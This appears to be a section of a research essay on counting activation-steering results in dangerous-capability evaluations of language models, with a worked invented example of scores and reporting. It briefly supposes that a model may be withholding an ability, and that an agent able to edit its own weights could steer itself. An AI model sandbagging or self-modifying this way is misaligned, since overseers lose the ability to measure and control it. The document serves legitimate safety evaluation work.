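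Anyone who holds a model's weights can steer it, so a steered result is direct evidence of what that person could make it do. This applies to every model whose weights are public, and also to stolen weights, which Anthropic and Google both consider in their policies. The person with the weights gets the same help whether the vector uncovered a latent capacity or created an ability through a hidden pathway.

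Evaluators still need to check that the vector doesn't contain the answers, because an adversary who already has the answers gains nothing from the model. They should also ask whether an adversary could find the vector. If the evaluators calculated it from a thousand solutions written by experts, few adversaries could do the same. People with the weights can also fine-tune the model, so evaluators should test both steering and fine-tuning and use the higher score.

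When a company lets customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights, a steered result is a warning about what those customers might be able to do. Evaluators can check it by fine-tuning the model under the same restrictions, with the same training service, a realistic amount of data, and any screening the company applies to that data. If the fine-tuned model reaches the same score, that is direct evidence of what a customer could do, and the steered score is no longer needed for that purpose.

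The two scores will often agree, because fine-tuning can often produce an effect similar to the vector's. But fine-tuning requires the customer to have examples that demonstrate the ability, or at least a way to recognize correct answers. The steered score may therefore overstate what customers can achieve where such examples are scarce.

A steered result is also a warning that users who can only write prompts may get the same behavior, even though they can't reproduce the steered activations. Evaluators can use the steered model's answers to guide their search for a prompt that works. For example, if the steered model always lists the possible cases before solving a problem, they can ask the unsteered model to do the same.

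When evaluators fail to find a prompt that brings out an ability, that is weaker evidence that users won't find one if the model has many users. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 would bring out the ability. A team that tries 2,000 prompts has about a 2 percent chance of finding one that works. If a million users each try one prompt, about ten will succeed. Real prompts are not random draws, and skilled evaluators should do better than average users, but users can try far more prompts than evaluators do.

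Later training could enable a model to do without steering what it now does only with steering. In the experiments on mathematical reasoning, steering recovered most of what reinforcement learning had added to base models, but little of what distillation had added. When steering brings out an ability, evaluators should therefore treat it as a warning that further training might do the same. If steering fails, that is almost no evidence that training would fail too, because training can also teach new skills. Even a success is not strong enough evidence for a forecast, since those experiments used the finished thinking models to choose when to steer.

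This warning can still affect when evaluators retest a model. Google sets "alert thresholds" to flag models that may reach a dangerous level before their next full assessment. If a model reaches the dangerous level when steered but not when prompted, the developer has good reason to retest it soon after any further training.

Finally, the model might use the ability without anyone trying to bring it out. A model normally can't add a vector to its own activations, so the steered result matters here only if the vector activates a mechanism that the model can also activate without steering. The result is nearly irrelevant if the vector has to be many times larger than any natural change in the activations. But if the vector works at a natural size and passes the tests from the previous section, the result is a warning that the model may be withholding the ability or may use it in some rare situation.

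Evaluators cannot check this warning by imitating an adversary, because they don't know what would lead the model to use the ability. They could instead search records of ordinary use for activations similar to the steered ones and read what the model wrote at those points. The answer changes for an AI agent that can modify its own weights or the software that runs it, such as one doing research for its developer. Evaluators should treat that agent like anyone else who has the weights, because it could steer itself.

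### Missed abilities and false alarms

The main reason to count steered results is that missing a dangerous ability can do much more harm than taking unnecessary precautions. Suppose it would do 50 times as much harm. Precautions are then worthwhile if the probability that the model has the ability is more than 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. A steered result that raised the probability from 1 to 5 percent would justify them, even though the model would still probably lack the ability.

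But some precautions are more disruptive than others. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the Critical level may require the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If an unnecessary halt did half as much harm as a missed ability, the probability would have to exceed one third to justify halting. Evaluators can often fine-tune the model or search for more prompts first, which is far less disruptive. A steered result can justify those checks even at a low probability, and evaluators can use the results to decide whether stronger measures are needed.

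Past experience also supports counting steered results. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have elicited previously latent abilities from many models, sometimes long after release. A developer can add safeguards to a hosted model at that point but cannot recall published weights. This history is a good argument for thorough elicitation before release, but a weaker one for steering in particular, because it does not show that steering would have found those abilities sooner.

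Those who would leave steered scores out can point to the risk of false alarms, which grows when evaluators try many vectors and keep the best. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 30 percent and that none of 100 vectors has any effect. On a test with 200 questions, each measured score will typically differ from 30 percent by about 3 points because of chance:

√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.032

The best of 100 independent scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or roughly 38 percent. The evaluators would seem to have found an 8-point improvement that doesn't exist. They can avoid this by using one set of questions to choose the vector and another to measure its score. Other sources of false alarms would remain, but they are a reason to check the result rather than ignore it.

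A second objection is that a steered score means little if nobody outside the laboratory could reproduce it. This is a good reason not to present the score as the model's ordinary performance when people can use the model only through prompts. But the score also shows what might become possible if access changes. OpenAI treats releasing the weights or allowing fine-tuning as a change that can require a new evaluation, and theft of the weights would change access too.

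Outside evaluators may also be unable to repeat the experiment because they lack access to the activations. The developer could let them rerun it on its own computers, using new questions and the same vector. The developer would then not have to publish a vector that brings out a dangerous ability.

The steering vector might also have supplied the answer. Testing it on held-out problems largely addresses this concern, but the vector may still have combined parts of the model that don't normally work together. That matters for predicting what users can do with prompts, but not for predicting what someone with the weights can do.

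A danger threshold can be misleading if the developer set it for a different kind of test. Suppose the developer chose 50 percent because models that reach this score with ordinary prompts give attackers real help. A steered model might score 62 percent but write too incoherently to be of use to anyone. Evaluators should therefore test whether the steered model can complete longer, realistic tasks before assuming that the same threshold applies.

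Being unable to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold is different from establishing that it has. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cases in which the company treated models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. If a model scores above the threshold when steered, evaluators should not rule out a dangerous ability until they have investigated. For most models without public weights, that score should not be enough to establish that ordinary users can bring the ability out.

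### How one result could change the report

In this invented example, evaluators give a model 200 new tasks that stand in for a dangerous skill, and the developer has set the danger threshold at 50 percent. The evaluators chose the steering vector and its strength using other tasks.

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Best prompt found | 30% |
| Random vectors of the same length, average | 33% |
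| Steering vector | 62% |
| Light fine-tuning | 60% |

With 200 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and the steered and fine-tuned scores are both above the threshold by more than that. Steering with random vectors did only about as well as the best prompt, so a general disturbance to the activations doesn't explain the steered score. Fine-tuning reached almost the same score without a steering vector, which makes it much more likely that the ability was mostly in the weights already.

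The evaluators could summarize the result like this:

> With the best prompt we found, the model solved 30 percent of the tasks. It solved 62 percent with steering and 60 percent after fine-tuning on 50 examples. People who can fine-tune the model or obtain its weights can raise its performance above the danger threshold. We have not found a prompt that does this, but we cannot rule one out.

Evaluators should also describe how they found the vector, how many they tried, where and how strongly they applied the chosen one, and whether the steered model still did well on ordinary tasks. If the developer has to choose a single classification, it should treat the model as above the threshold.

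Now suppose the fine-tuned model scores 34 percent and everything else stays the same. This is too close to 30 percent to show any improvement. The evaluators should still report the steered score of 62 percent, but they no longer have a second method to support it. The table compares what they could conclude in each case.

| Who might bring the ability out | If fine-tuning reaches 60% | If fine-tuning reaches 34% |
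|---|---|---|
| User with prompts only | Not shown, but a serious warning | Not shown, and a weaker warning |
| Customer who can fine-tune | Shown to be above the threshold | Not shown by the training tried |
| Anyone with the weights | Shown to be above the threshold | Shown to be above the threshold, by steering only |
| Later training run | Likely to bring it out | Uncertain |
| The model itself | Possible, so test for a natural mechanism | Little evidence unless the vector passes those tests |

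The third row stays above the threshold because someone with the weights could use the same kind of vector. So the lower fine-tuned score is not reassuring if the developer plans to publish the model. The evaluators would only need to add that the result depends on someone finding a suitable vector.

For a hosted model, the evaluators need to find out why steering brought out the ability and fine-tuning didn't. The fine-tuning may have been too light or used poor examples, or the model may have a safeguard that resists it. Or the vector may have created the ability by pushing the model into an unusual state. The evaluators could try a smaller vector and fine-tune again with different examples. Until they finish these checks, they should describe the steered result as unconfirmed and not claim the model is below the threshold.

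More fine-tuning may not settle the question. If the score rises to 61 percent only after 20,000 examples, the training may have taught the model the skill. The evaluators should report scores for several amounts of training, such as 34 percent after 50 examples, 38 percent after 1,000 and 61 percent after 20,000. A customer with 20,000 examples could still bring the model above the threshold, but the higher score would be poor evidence that the original model had a latent capacity.

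If the scores stay near 30 percent with different examples and a long search for prompts, and the vector works only at an unnatural size, the evaluators could reasonably conclude that ordinary users are unlikely to bring out the ability. They should still publish the 62 percent with that conclusion, so that if the developer later decides to release the weights, it will already know that steering can bring the model above the threshold.
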